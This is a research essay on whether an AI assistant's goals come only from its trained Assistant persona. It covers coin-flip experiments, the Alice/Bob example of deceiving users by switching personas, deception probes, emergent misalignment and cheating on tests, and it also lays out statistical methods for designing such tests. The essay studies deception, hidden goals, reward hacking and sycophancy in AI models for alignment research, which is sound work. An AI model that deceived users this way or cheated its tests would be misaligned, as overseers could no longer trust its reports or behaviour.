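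All of these results come from one Qwen model, and Nadaf extracted the subspace from its post-trained version. The directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but they may not have come from pretraining. Post-training teaches a model to prefer careful advice to reckless advice on every subject, which alone could create a contrast shared by medicine, finance, sport and code. Repeating the extraction on the Qwen base model would test this, and Nadaf ranks it as the most valuable measurement he did not make.

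## Text outside the assistant's turn

Post-training usually adjusts only what the model writes as the Assistant. If the model still seems to pursue goals while it writes a user's message or a computer file, those goals may belong to something other than the Assistant. Such text is therefore evidence about completeness, the claim that the Assistant's traits account for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour.

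### Where the goals might lie

Marks and colleagues compare several views of where an AI assistant's agency lies. They use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

The shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at one extreme. It holds that the network is an agent with its own goals, perhaps inscrutable ones, and that the Assistant is a mask it could take off. The operating system view is at the other extreme. It holds that the network is a neutral simulator and that only the simulated characters have goals. A relaxed version of this view allows post-training to add simple extras to the simulator, such as a filter against sexual content.

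The router view lies in between. Here post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to play. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might try out personas until one of them holds the user's attention, even though none of the personas wants to hold it. (When a reader suggested that there could be a whole range of mechanisms between a simple router and a shoggoth, one of the essay's authors agreed.)

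Two further views add something human-like behind the Assistant. On the actor view, another persona plays the Assistant. A faithful actor keeps its own goals out of the performance, but an unfaithful one might use the role to pursue them, like an actor playing Hamlet who has the prince call for higher pay for actors. On the author or narrative view, the Assistant is a character in a story that has its own direction. Even a sincerely helpful Assistant could be in a story like *Breaking Bad*, where a decent character is gradually corrupted.

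These views suggest different things about text that is not the Assistant's:

| View | What has the goals | Expected text outside the Assistant's turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoggoth | The network | Signs of the same goals whoever is speaking, wherever showing them is useful |
| Operating system | Simulated characters only | Text like the base model's |
| Router | Characters, and to a limited extent the mechanism that picks them | Mostly text like the base model's, since the mechanism may not work far from its training conversations |
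| Actor | A second persona behind the Assistant | Signs of the actor's goals in its other roles, if it is unfaithful |
| Author or narrative | The story or its implied author | Other people's lines and chance events that suit the story |

### A poem request without the chat format

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, and filled in the rest of the file's metadata instead of writing a poem. The researchers report that post-trained models usually behave like base models in such settings, and take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views.

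The notebook file is good evidence against an agent that tries to be helpful in every text it writes, but weak evidence against an agent with other goals. An agent with other goals would have little to gain from showing them in a notebook's metadata and would probably have produced the same file.

Some effects of post-training do extend beyond the Assistant's turn. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, again with no chat format, the model changed the subject every time.

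### The coin flip

In the most striking exception, the user's message stops mid-sentence. The user offers the model two tasks, says a coin flip will decide between them, flips the coin and writes that "it came up". The model then supplies the user's next word.

In one example, heads on a coin flip meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 inputs, pairing each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, under both assignments of heads and tails. Using both assignments rules out a bias toward the word "heads" as the explanation. Claude systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome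 a probability of about 50%.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on 13 sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Nguyen used 400 inputs, which also varied the order of the tasks, and measured

bias = average of [P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)]

so that a fair coin scores 0. Base models scored close to 0, with one mild exception. Post-trained models mostly favoured the harmless task, and did so more strongly as they got larger, although Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly the other way. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.62, which means that it gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 81%.

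A mundane explanation is that post-training taught the models what users tend to ask for. Nguyen replies that safety training contains many malicious requests, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful requests, not fewer. I don't find this decisive, because most requests in post-training may still be harmless. A second experiment is more convincing. It used models that other researchers had made broadly misaligned by training them to give bad advice in reply to ordinary requests. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B became negative after training on extreme sports advice (−0.14) and on risky financial advice (−0.17), and that of Qwen 2.5 14B fell to about 0.11. The bias therefore seems to depend on what the Assistant is like, since the users in this training data were harmless and a model that had learned only about users should not have changed its prediction in this way.

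### Explaining the coin flip afterwards

Marks and colleagues show how three of the views can explain the result. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict situations in which things go as the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text, perhaps into every character the model plays. The other two views can also be adjusted to explain it. A router may have picked a well-meaning user, and an actor who plays the Assistant may also be playing the user.

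The experiment refutes the strictest operating system view, on which a post-trained model still predicts the user's words neutrally. But if each of the remaining views, once adjusted, gives the result a probability of 0.9, for example, the result favours none of them over the others. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence either way.

Researchers could test a gap in the leakage explanation. A user who shares the Assistant's tastes may hope for heads, but he can bias the result only by misreporting the flip. If the traits leak only into characters, the bias should therefore shrink when the result comes from an automatic log, whereas on the narrative view it should stay about the same. The broader version of the leakage explanation, in which the traits leak into everything the model writes, would fit both outcomes.

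Another problem is that all the disliked tasks are harmful. A simple filter against text that leads to harm could produce the same bias without any preference between tasks. Nguyen found more bias for pairs of tasks where the Assistant's stated preference was stronger (a correlation of 0.46 after pooling six models), but a filter might also respond more strongly to the most harmful tasks.

Pairs of harmless tasks would avoid this problem, and models have preferences between harmless things. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had said they preferred, and models remained biased even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. They made these choices in the Assistant's turn, so explaining the bias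 requires no source of goals outside the Assistant. But if the same bias appeared when models completed a coin flip in the user's turn, a filter against harm could not explain it.

Nguyen considers two readings of the results. Either the Assistant is still a character, but one that affects how the model predicts other speakers, or post-training has put preferences into the predictor itself. To tell these apart, Nguyen suggests training models to play other distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character. But such training could also change the predictor's preferences. Setting the new character by prompt would not change the network's parameters. If prompting the model to play a sadist reversed the bias, the bias would depend on the character being played. If the bias stayed the same, it would more likely have been fixed in the network by training.

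### Features that only the post-trained model has

If post-training created a new source of goals, it might also leave new representations in the network. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In that study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a direction in both models, and the researchers compare the directions' lengths:

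score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) ÷ the larger of the two]

A feature that both models use equally scores ½, and one that only the chat model uses scores 1.

The count depends a good deal on how the crosscoder is trained. The standard method penalises the length of a feature's directions, which can shrink the base direction to nothing even when the base model uses the feature a little. It can also miss a concept that the base model represents with a combination of other features. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone had one of these faults. A different training method found more features that really were specific to the chat model, concerning refusals, false information, personal questions and chat-format markers.

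The low percentage is weak evidence for completeness, because it would probably be low even if completeness were false. A router might need only one new feature, to detect the topic on which to switch personas, and a new goal could combine old features in a new way. On the other hand, a new feature for refusals may be part of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues acknowledge they have no good way to tell whether the new features extend the Assistant or are something learned from scratch.

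### Alice, Bob and deception without a liar

Marks and colleagues use an invented example to show how a model could deceive a user even though none of its characters is dishonest. In the example, a model learns two personas in pretraining: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. A developer then trains the model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

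The model might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and lies about them. It might instead play the honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions the 2024 Olympics. Bob doesn't know who won, and Alice isn't answering, so "no persona is ever lying". Both behaviors mislead the user, but a developer who checked only whether each character was honest would miss the switch.

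A single question about two events might distinguish an Alice who lies only about the Olympics from Bob. Suppose a user asks who won the 2022 football World Cup and who won the most medals at the 2024 Olympics. Alice can answer the first half, but Bob can't answer either half. This would not work on a model that switched personas halfway through its reply.

### Would a deception probe notice the switch?

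A reader of the PSM essay proposed looking at the activations instead. A researcher would train a probe on deception by a lying character, then check whether it also detects deception by switching. Applied to an assistant that falsely denies knowing something, the views seem to predict the following:

| View | Probe's score on the false denial | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | High | Only a character can deceive, so the character is lying |
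| Router | Low | The character speaking is sincere |
| Shoggoth | Uncertain | The network's own way of deceiving may not resemble a human character's |
| Unfaithful actor | High | A human-like persona knows the truth and hides it |
| Author or narrative | Low | The deception belongs to the plot, and the speaker may be sincere |

A high score would count against a router. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a poor probe would also give one.

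As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test, though several groups have done parts of it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built a direction from eight deceptive and seven honest characters played by small Llama models, and this direction helped detect deception in data sets they had not used to build it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to collect lies told in character. The researchers instruct a model to play a liar, then delete the instructions but keep the conversation. The model often continues to lie in its next reply, even without the instructions.

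Al Zami and colleagues, who cite the Alice and Bob case, came closest. They tested their persona directions on a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. The directions built from the ordinary model scored near chance. The best direction rebuilt from the trained model reached an AUROC of 0.641, well within the range of random directions. A model that switches to an ignorant persona would give this result. But on ordinary Llama, the same kind of direction also did no better than the best random ones when lies and honest denials had identical wording, so its failure here is little evidence of switching.

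A convincing test needs models whose method of deceiving is already known. Another reader pointed out that researchers can easily train a model to change persona on a cue, so they could build a switching model on purpose, along with a lying model and an honestly ignorant one. All three should give the same denial, word for word. A second probe, for whether the network has the answer available, would help to interpret the first:

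| | Deception probe high | Deception probe low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Network has the answer** | A character is lying | The model has switched to an ignorant character |
| **Network lacks the answer** | The deception probe is detecting something else | The denial is honest |

The network would probably still represent the answer while Bob was speaking, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted role-play leaves a model's own representation of truth mostly intact. Detecting this may be harder. Al Zami and colleagues' direction for knowledge scored 0.861 on the gender-denying Llama, slightly above the 0.824 cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions, but only 0.440 on a Mistral model trained the same way. A deception probe should score high on the lying model and low on the ignorant one before anyone interprets its score on the switching model.

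### Heavier reinforcement learning

Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, without any human games, have reached superhuman play in chess and Go. Their goal-directed behaviour can't come from personas, because they never learned any. As developers train language models with more reinforcement learning, we might expect the Assistant persona to account for less of their behaviour.

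Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training would give non-persona agency more opportunity to form. But they argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, and that simulating a character is a simple way to produce the behaviour developers reward. The evidence on how much post-training teaches is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression is that PSM did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurement.

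In the discussion of the essay, a reader suggested that reinforcement learning may instead distort the Assistant itself until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. One author compared this to mammals' forelimbs, which share an ancestor but have become very different. Completeness could then still be true, because all the goals would belong to the Assistant, but knowing about human characters would be less help in predicting its behavior.

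OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which allows a first look at where the bias arises. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, Nguyen found that the coin-flip bias rose to about 0.40 when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. During reinforcement learning, the bias stayed there in one prompt format and rose further in the other. The parallel OLMo 3 Think model went through the same kinds of stages, including reinforcement learning, but its bias stayed near the base model's. So reinforcement learning alone did not produce the bias here, and the content of the preference data seems to matter more.

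G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how much more certain OLMo-3 32B is about the next word when it reads its own text instead of another model's. The base model showed essentially no difference. Training on example replies produced a difference only in the Assistant's turn, and training on preferences extended it to other text. Reinforcement learning then widened it, most of all outside the Assistant's turn. This shows that reinforcement learning can have effects well beyond the Assistant's turn, but the effect measured here is recognition of the model's own text, which is not a goal.

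To measure completeness more directly, researchers could follow a goal that training rewards but that most characters lack, such as making a program pass its tests by cheating. At each checkpoint, and in each new model, they would

1. count how often the goal appears when the model plays characters who would reject it, such as a scrupulous engineer in a story;
2. retrain the Assistant to reject the goal too, until it cheats no more than a fixed amount;
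3. count again, and divide the second rate by the first.

If the goal had leaked from the Assistant, retraining the Assistant to remove it should also remove most of it from the other characters. Suppose retraining cuts their cheating from 20% to 4% in one model, leaving a fifth of it, and from 20% to 14% in its successor, leaving seven tenths. If the remaining share rose steadily over several models, that would suggest the goal depended less and less on the Assistant. The measure could miss some cases, since retraining the Assistant may also remove a goal that belongs to the network.

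Nguyen's results show why the fixed amount in the second step matters. Misalignment training reduced the coin-flip bias less in Qwen 2.5 32B than in the 14B model. This could be because larger models have preferences of their own, or because the larger model's Assistant changed less. Nguyen measured the Assistant's own preferences in the ordinary models but not in the misaligned ones, so the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

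## How to build a test that a persona claim could fail

Most studies leave at least one good rival account untested, usually because the experiment had no comparison for which the rival and the persona claim predict different results. Adding one afterwards is often impossible, so it helps to plan the test around the rival from the start.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to detect whether the character who is speaking is a pirate. She could test it as follows.

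1. She chooses one of the six persona claims. Here it is decodability, so a success will not show that the model uses the information.
2. She names a rival account. The obvious one is that the probe detects nautical wording.
3. She looks for a result on which the two accounts differ. In one story, a pirate disguises himself as a bishop and preaches a sermon. If the activations carry information about the character, the probe should still detect a pirate. If they carry only wording, it should not.
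4. She writes down a result that would refute the claim. For example, she will give it up if the probe scores the pirate's sermon above a real bishop's in fewer than 60 of 100 pairs of stories.
5. She builds matched controls. Both stories in a pair contain the same pirate, the same bishop and the same sermon, word for word, and differ only in which man is in the pulpit.
6. She estimates how often the test passes when the claim is false. She can build several hundred probes by the same recipe from arbitrary groups of characters, as Al Zami and colleagues did with their random persona bank, and count how many pass.
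7. She checks that the test can detect a true effect. If the probe misses a pirate who is speaking as himself, she can't learn anything from its failure on the sermon.

Readers can check a finished paper against a shorter list:

| Point | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Named rival | A specific alternative account, with a reason why it predicts a different result |
| Prediction fixed in advance | A dated record of the predicted result, from before the data came in |
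| Matched control | A comparison that differs from the main condition only in the feature said to matter |
| Measured false-pass rate | How often the same procedure passes in cases where the claim is false |
| Stated refuting result | A result that would have led the researchers to give up the claim |

The prediction and the refuting result are separate points because a result can miss the prediction without refuting the claim. Readers can tell which of Nadaf's predictions failed, and by how much, only because he had set numerical limits for them.

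### Bees, crows and university mugs

Of the six claims, bundling most needs a better test, because a general quality such as harmfulness can explain so much of the evidence for it. The closest published experiment is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, an adviser is helpful and starts talking about bees if someone tells him not to do something. In the other half, the adviser is dismissive and talks about crows instead.

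The researchers then told the Assistant not to do something during an ordinary chat. It brought up the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the preference reversed. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, so the result can't come from a link between bees and kindness in ordinary English.

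This looks like bundling, since an arbitrary habit followed a disposition, but the model may only have learned to mention bees after polite text and crows after curt text, without representing a character. *Story Imprinting* argues that repeated words can't explain the results, and suggests that the model's internal state during the chat resembles its state at the same point in the stories. That explanation works equally well whether the state represents a character or only a tone.

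Another of its experiments, on GPT-4.1, controls for tone. The researchers wrote stories that left the name of the adviser's university blank, on a mug or a sweatshirt for instance, and filled in the names only at the end. The Assistant picked up the habits of advisers from places like Yale 49.6% of the time, and those of advisers from places like Wichita State 21.7% of the time. Tone is a poor explanation for this gap, but prestige is a possible one, because the model may learn more from any text that mentions Yale. However, the paper cites earlier work in which the credibility of a source made little difference. Giving the Yale mug to the person who asks for advice would help test the prestige explanation. If the mere mention of Yale is enough, the effect should remain.

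The same paper has a good example of why a matched control is useful. In some stories, the advisers argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. The original GPT-4.1 chose a charity for future generations 16.3% of the time. After training on stories in which the elite advisers sided with future generations, it did so 71.8% of the time. But a control model, trained on stories that paired universities and opinions at random, did so 69.2% of the time. So almost all of the increase came from training on stories about this debate, not from pairing the elite advisers with that side. The pairing did matter when the elite advisers argued for people alive today, as the model trained on those stories chose the charity for future generations only 44.8% of the time.

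*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character's replies in one subject showed the same trait in other subjects, such as health and car maintenance. This is evidence that one trait can spread across subjects, but bundling means that one trait brings another with it.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini about three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits without showing any examples. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of the habits, and asked for its name. After German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the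 time, compared with 49% before it had seen any replies. It did not reliably name the right chatbot for the other two habits, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Each chatbot had roughly one habit, so its name was the only other trait the test could check for.

### John, Sam and the viola

A reader of the PSM essay suggested a more direct test. A developer trains a model on documents about an AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. The developer then trains the model to like the beach and checks whether it also comes to like football and Renaissance art. The reader also asked what would happen if the documents described Sam too, who likes the beach but prefers basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. The reader expected John's other tastes to appear, citing a 2026 paper by Li and others, possibly *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study of training on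 documents about a model's intended behaviour.

These traits make a weak test because football and the beach already appear together in a lot of text. *Story Imprinting* has a result with the same weakness. Models trained on stories whose advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over things like romance novels 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories. Someone who enjoys spreadsheets may well enjoy logic puzzles, but the two activities are also similar, so the increase could come from that similarity rather than from a persona.

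Arbitrary traits and coin tosses remove such links. One run of the experiment would go like this:

1. A program draws two names, two rare habits and two tastes from long lists. A coin toss decides which taste goes with which habit. John might end every reply by naming a river, and love violas, while Sam ends his by naming a knot, and loves oboes.
2. The researcher trains a fresh copy of a model on several thousand stories about John and Sam.
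3. A second coin toss picks one of the two habits, say John's. The researcher fine-tunes the Assistant to end its replies by naming a river, using ordinary questions that mention neither John nor music.
4. She asks the Assistant 101 questions that come down to a choice between violas and oboes. The run is a match if most answers favour the taste of the character whose habit she trained, which here means violas.

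The next run starts again with new names, traits and coin tosses.

Bundling predicts that an Assistant who keeps naming rivers will also love violas, because it is probably John, and John loves violas. This only works if the habit is rare. If John quoted proverbs instead, even PSM would predict an Assistant like one of the many proverb-quoting grandmothers in the pretraining text, rather than one like John.

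The coin tosses fix the chance rate of a match at 0.5, whichever instrument the model tends to choose. Suppose it chooses oboes in 90% of runs regardless of its training. The first toss makes oboes the matching answer half the time, so the probability of a match is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. The second toss is needed because stories alone can change the Assistant, as the bees and crows did. If the stories have already made it resemble John, it will choose violas before the habit training starts. But in half of the runs the researcher will then train Sam's habit, and violas will count as a mismatch.

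Plain association is still a possible explanation. Rivers and violas appear in the same stories, so training a model on one might make the other more likely without a representation of John linking them. Imran and colleagues raise this possibility for their chatbots, whose names and descriptions may have ended up with similar encodings. They point out that association alone would not let a model answer a question like "which chatbot would not have written this?"

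The researcher therefore needs a second set of runs as a control, with stories that use the same sentences but give them to different people. One person names a river, another praises violas, and the names change from story to story, so that nobody has both traits. Rivers and violas still appear as close together as in the main runs. The control runs should match about as often as the main runs if the association account is right, but stay near 0.5 if the bundling account is right.

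### Twenty runs

If each run matches with probability p, the probability of at least 15 matches in 20 independent runs is

P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 20. For p = 0.5 this comes to 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576, or 0.021. That is the false-pass rate when the traits have no link at all. If the true match rate is 0.8, the test passes with probability 0.80, which is its power. The researcher can also fix a refuting result beforehand:

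| Matches out of 20 | Probability if the rate is 0.5 | Probability if the rate is 0.8 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or more | 0.021 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 13 or 14 | 0.11 | 0.16 | Undecided |
| 12 or fewer | 0.87 | 0.03 | Refutes a rate of 0.8 or more |

Lowering the bar to 14 matches would raise the power to 0.91 but nearly triple the false-pass rate, to 0.058. Raising it to 16 would cut the false-pass rate to 0.006 and the power to 0.63.

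Now suppose that 16 runs match. The severity of a claim that the true rate is above some value is the probability of fewer than 16 matches if the rate were exactly that value:

| Claim | Severity with 16 matches |
| --- | --- |
| The match rate is above 0.5 | 0.994 |
| The match rate is above 0.6 | 0.95 |
| The match rate is above 0.7 | 0.76 |
| The match rate is above 0.8 | 0.37 |

Matching on 16 out of 20 trials is excellent evidence of some link but poor evidence of a link stronger than 0.8, even though the observed rate is exactly 80%. Reporting only "p < 0.01" would hide this difference.

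In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour distinguishes severity from power. The researcher calculates power from the threshold of 15 matches she set beforehand, and severity from the 16 matches she got. Glymour also proves that a fixed standard of severity does not become stricter as data accumulate. If the true rate is exactly 0.7, up to 5% of experiments will reach a severity of 0.95 for the claim that the rate is above 0.7, whether they have 20 runs or 20,000. A researcher who wants to make this mistake less often in larger experiments has to raise the standard too.

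The false-pass rate of 0.021 also assumes that association does not affect the matches. If the control runs match 70% of the time, association alone would give the main runs 15 or more matches with probability 0.42, so 16 matches would be weak evidence for bundling. Even a control result of 10 out of 20 would barely be enough, because by Fisher's exact test a gap as large as 16 against 10 arises by chance about 5% of the time. A proper comparison needs more than 20 runs in each set.

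A better arrangement of the stories makes the two accounts predict opposite answers. Whenever John names a river, a bystander praises oboes, and John's love of violas comes up only in stories without rivers. Association through shared stories then favours oboes, while bundling still favours violas. If association lowers the match rate to 0.3, the test will pass by accident about once in 23,000 attempts. But both effects could be real and cancel out, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

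The name "John" could still link the words for rivers and violas. The stories could avoid this by calling him the ferryman in one place and Anna's brother in another, with a few separate stories to establish that these are the same man. A model that still connected his traits would have had to infer that both descriptions refer to him, which is a good part of what representing a character means.

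### When the test fails

Suppose only 11 of the 20 runs match. To measure how severely this null result tests a higher match rate, we calculate the probability of more than 11 matches if that rate were true. The probability is 0.99 for a rate of 0.8, 0.89 for 0.7 and 0.60 for 0.6. The result is therefore strong evidence against a match rate of 0.8 but little evidence against 0.6, so 20 runs could easily miss a weak tendency to bundle.

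The researcher should also rule out more mundane explanations. She can ask the model which instrument John loves, to check that it learned this, and confirm that the Assistant does name rivers. She can also tell the model "You are John" and see whether it then prefers violas. If it doesn't, the instrument questions may be unable to detect John at all. The habit training may also have made the model forget the stories. Imran and colleagues suspect something similar happened when they trained GPT-4o, step by step, to use more words beginning with vowels. The model identified itself as Axolotl increasingly often at first, then less often as training continued.

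If all these checks succeed, a null result refutes the claim that a model will bundle the traits of any character it has learned about from a few thousand stories. It does not refute bundling for characters such as the internet troll, who may appear millions of times in the pretraining data. It also doesn't test claims about decodability, causation or inheritance. Because only one of six combinations of model and chatbot worked for Imran and colleagues, a failure in a single model is weak evidence about others.

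Passing the test would show that a model can connect arbitrary traits through an invented character. But emergent misalignment might still result from a general quality of harmfulness rather than from this ability.

### What to count

If the researcher trains a single model, asks it 100 questions, and gets violas every time, she has only as much evidence as one coin toss provides. A model that always prefers violas would match on all 100 questions whenever the coin made violas the matching taste, so the result had a 50% chance of occurring with no link between the traits. She should count the units she assigned at random, which here are the runs.

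Studies with thousands of data points can have very few independent units. Costa and Vicente, who proposed that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to portray characters, recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 persona prompts. They measured how many directions the personas effectively vary along:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² ÷ Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If ten directions carry equal variation, PR is 10, and if one carries nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. PR was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. But they trained one model on each kind of code. A thousand personas measure the difference between those two models precisely, and leave open whether a second round of training would produce the same difference. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that their intervals hold the models fixed.

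*Story Imprinting* does better, because it repeats its training with several random seeds (usually four) and bases its error bars on them. But every seed uses the same stories, so if the stories about dismissive advisers happened to be duller, every run would have the same flaw. In the John and Sam design, each run needs its own stories as well as its own seed.

### Errors by the judge

A program can score a choice between violas and oboes, but scoring most traits of interest, such as kindness or deceit, requires a judge model. How the judge's errors affect the test depends on what causes them.

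Random errors by the judge make a true effect harder to detect. If the true match rate is 0.8 and the judge gets one run in six wrong, the observed rate is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, and power falls from 0.80 to 0.42. The false-pass rate does not change, because random errors leave a true rate of 0.5 at 0.5.

A judge that leans towards the expected answer is more dangerous. If it can see which taste the coin assigned to John and counts unclear answers as matches, it might raise the match rate from 0.5 to 0.6 when the traits have no link. The false-pass rate then rises from 0.021 to 0.126. Hiding the coin tosses from the judge prevents this. A general bias towards violas does no harm, because the coin makes violas the wrong answer half the time.

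A researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from a judge's correct label. In one *Story Imprinting* experiment, the advisers in some stories give subtly harmful advice after an insult, and the researchers tested whether the Assistant would do the same. GPT-4.1 almost never did so after training on harmless stories alone, but Kimi-K2.6 did so noticeably often even without fine-tuning. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that Kimi-K2.6 had taken the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice and had reversed that advice to please the user. The new advice was harmful, as the judge recorded, but the cause was sycophancy rather than revenge. To address this, the researchers also ran a version with fixed user messages.

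### Endless ways to be false

To calculate a test's severity, researchers have to decide which alternatives to the claim to consider. "The model represents John as a character" can be false in endlessly many ways, including some nobody has thought of, so no one can calculate the chance of 15 matches under all of them.

Mayo and Spanos concentrate on narrower claims about a quantity in a statistical model, such as "the match rate is above 0.5". This claim is false only if the rate is 0.5 or lower, and a false claim is most likely to pass the test when the rate is exactly 0.5. The 0.021 therefore covers every way the claim can be false, as long as the runs are independent. It does not cover the inference from a match rate to a character. Each control covers one way that inference can go wrong, and readers who think of another way can add a control for it.

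For this reason, *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) defines severity against named competitors. It criticises Mayo's version using her own example of a plant that discharges cooling water. The water is normally about 150°F, and a mean of 153°F would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F. The claim that the true mean is above 153°F has a severity of 0.16, so it is poorly tested. But the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100°F, even though an average of 152°F would then be alarming.

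This criticism is fair when a report gives only the 0.16. But the alarm is about a different claim, that the water is far hotter than it should be, and the severity of that claim is close to 1. Persona tests should therefore report severity against both the chance rate and the effect size of interest.

Lowering the chance rate also helps. Suppose each run had four characters with four instruments, so that the chance rate was 0.25. Requiring 10 matches out of 20 would give a false-pass rate of 0.014, and the test would detect a true match rate of 0.6 with probability 0.87. The prediction is riskier because it picks out one instrument from four, and the experiment takes little extra work.

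### Bayesian measures of support

Many statisticians would not use error rates at all once the data are in. They would compare how well two hypotheses predicted the result. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor:

BF = P(data | H₁) ÷ P(data | H₀)

For the viola experiment, H₀ is a match rate of 0.5. The alternative can be specific (the rate is 0.8) or vague (the rate is anywhere between 0.5 and 1, with all values equally likely):

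| Alternative to a rate of 0.5 | 16 of 20 runs match | 11 of 20 runs match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is 0.8 | 47 to 1 in favour | 22 to 1 against |
| The rate is between 0.5 and 1 | 21 to 1 in favour | 2.5 to 1 against |

A specific hypothesis gains more support than a vague one when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. Van Dongen and colleagues find this pattern in an invented trial of two treatments. When the data fitted both hypotheses, a specific hypothesis about the success rates got more support from 4 patients per treatment (a Bayes factor, or BF, of 4.37) than a vague one got from 20 (3.89). They treat severity as a property of the experiment's design. A good experiment is one that can be expected to produce strong evidence, which they measure by averaging the absolute value of log BF over all possible results. If two hypotheses predict much the same results, the average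 is near zero and the experiment is not worth running.

Up to this point, a Bayesian and a follower of Mayo would give the persona researcher nearly the same advice. They disagree about whether it matters that she could have stopped early but didn't. Suppose she planned to look after 10 runs and stop if at least 9 matched. This extra chance to pass raises her false-pass rate from 0.021 to 0.027, which makes the test less severe. The Bayes factor for 16 matches out of 20 is 47 to 1 with or without the early look. Each calculation takes a few lines, so she can report both, along with her stopping rule.

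### Plans that change

Researchers usually fix a prediction in advance by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated plan before they collect data. The standard argument for preregistration is that unreported tests raise the false-pass rate. If someone runs three independent tests, each with a 5% false-pass rate, and reports only the one that passed, the actual rate is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. With a deposited plan, readers can see that there were two other tests.

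Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that preregistration often fails in practice to let readers work out a test's false-pass rate. Across five fields, about three quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans. Many departures are sensible, such as switching to a better statistical test when the data break an assumption. But a researcher willing to make such changes would make different ones with different data. Nobody can list all the possible changes or, therefore, calculate the false-pass rate of the whole procedure. On Rubin's argument, this is true even of a study that happened to follow its plan exactly.

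Rubin adds that the plan is irrelevant on Popper's own account, where what matters is whether the result was improbable given what people already knew and whether a serious rival theory predicted something else. Critics can judge both after the fact. Relying on their judgment is reasonable when other laboratories can easily repeat the work, but less reassuring when only one company has access to the model, because outsiders then can't find out how many unsuccessful versions came first.

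Small changes in procedure do occur in persona research. *Story Imprinting* counts a reply as showing the bee or crow habit if the judge scores it above 5 out of 10, but in the university experiment a score of exactly 5 is enough. This change is unlikely to have created the difference between the rates of 49.6% and 21.7%. If the rates were closer, it could matter, and a reader would want to know when the researchers chose the cut-off.

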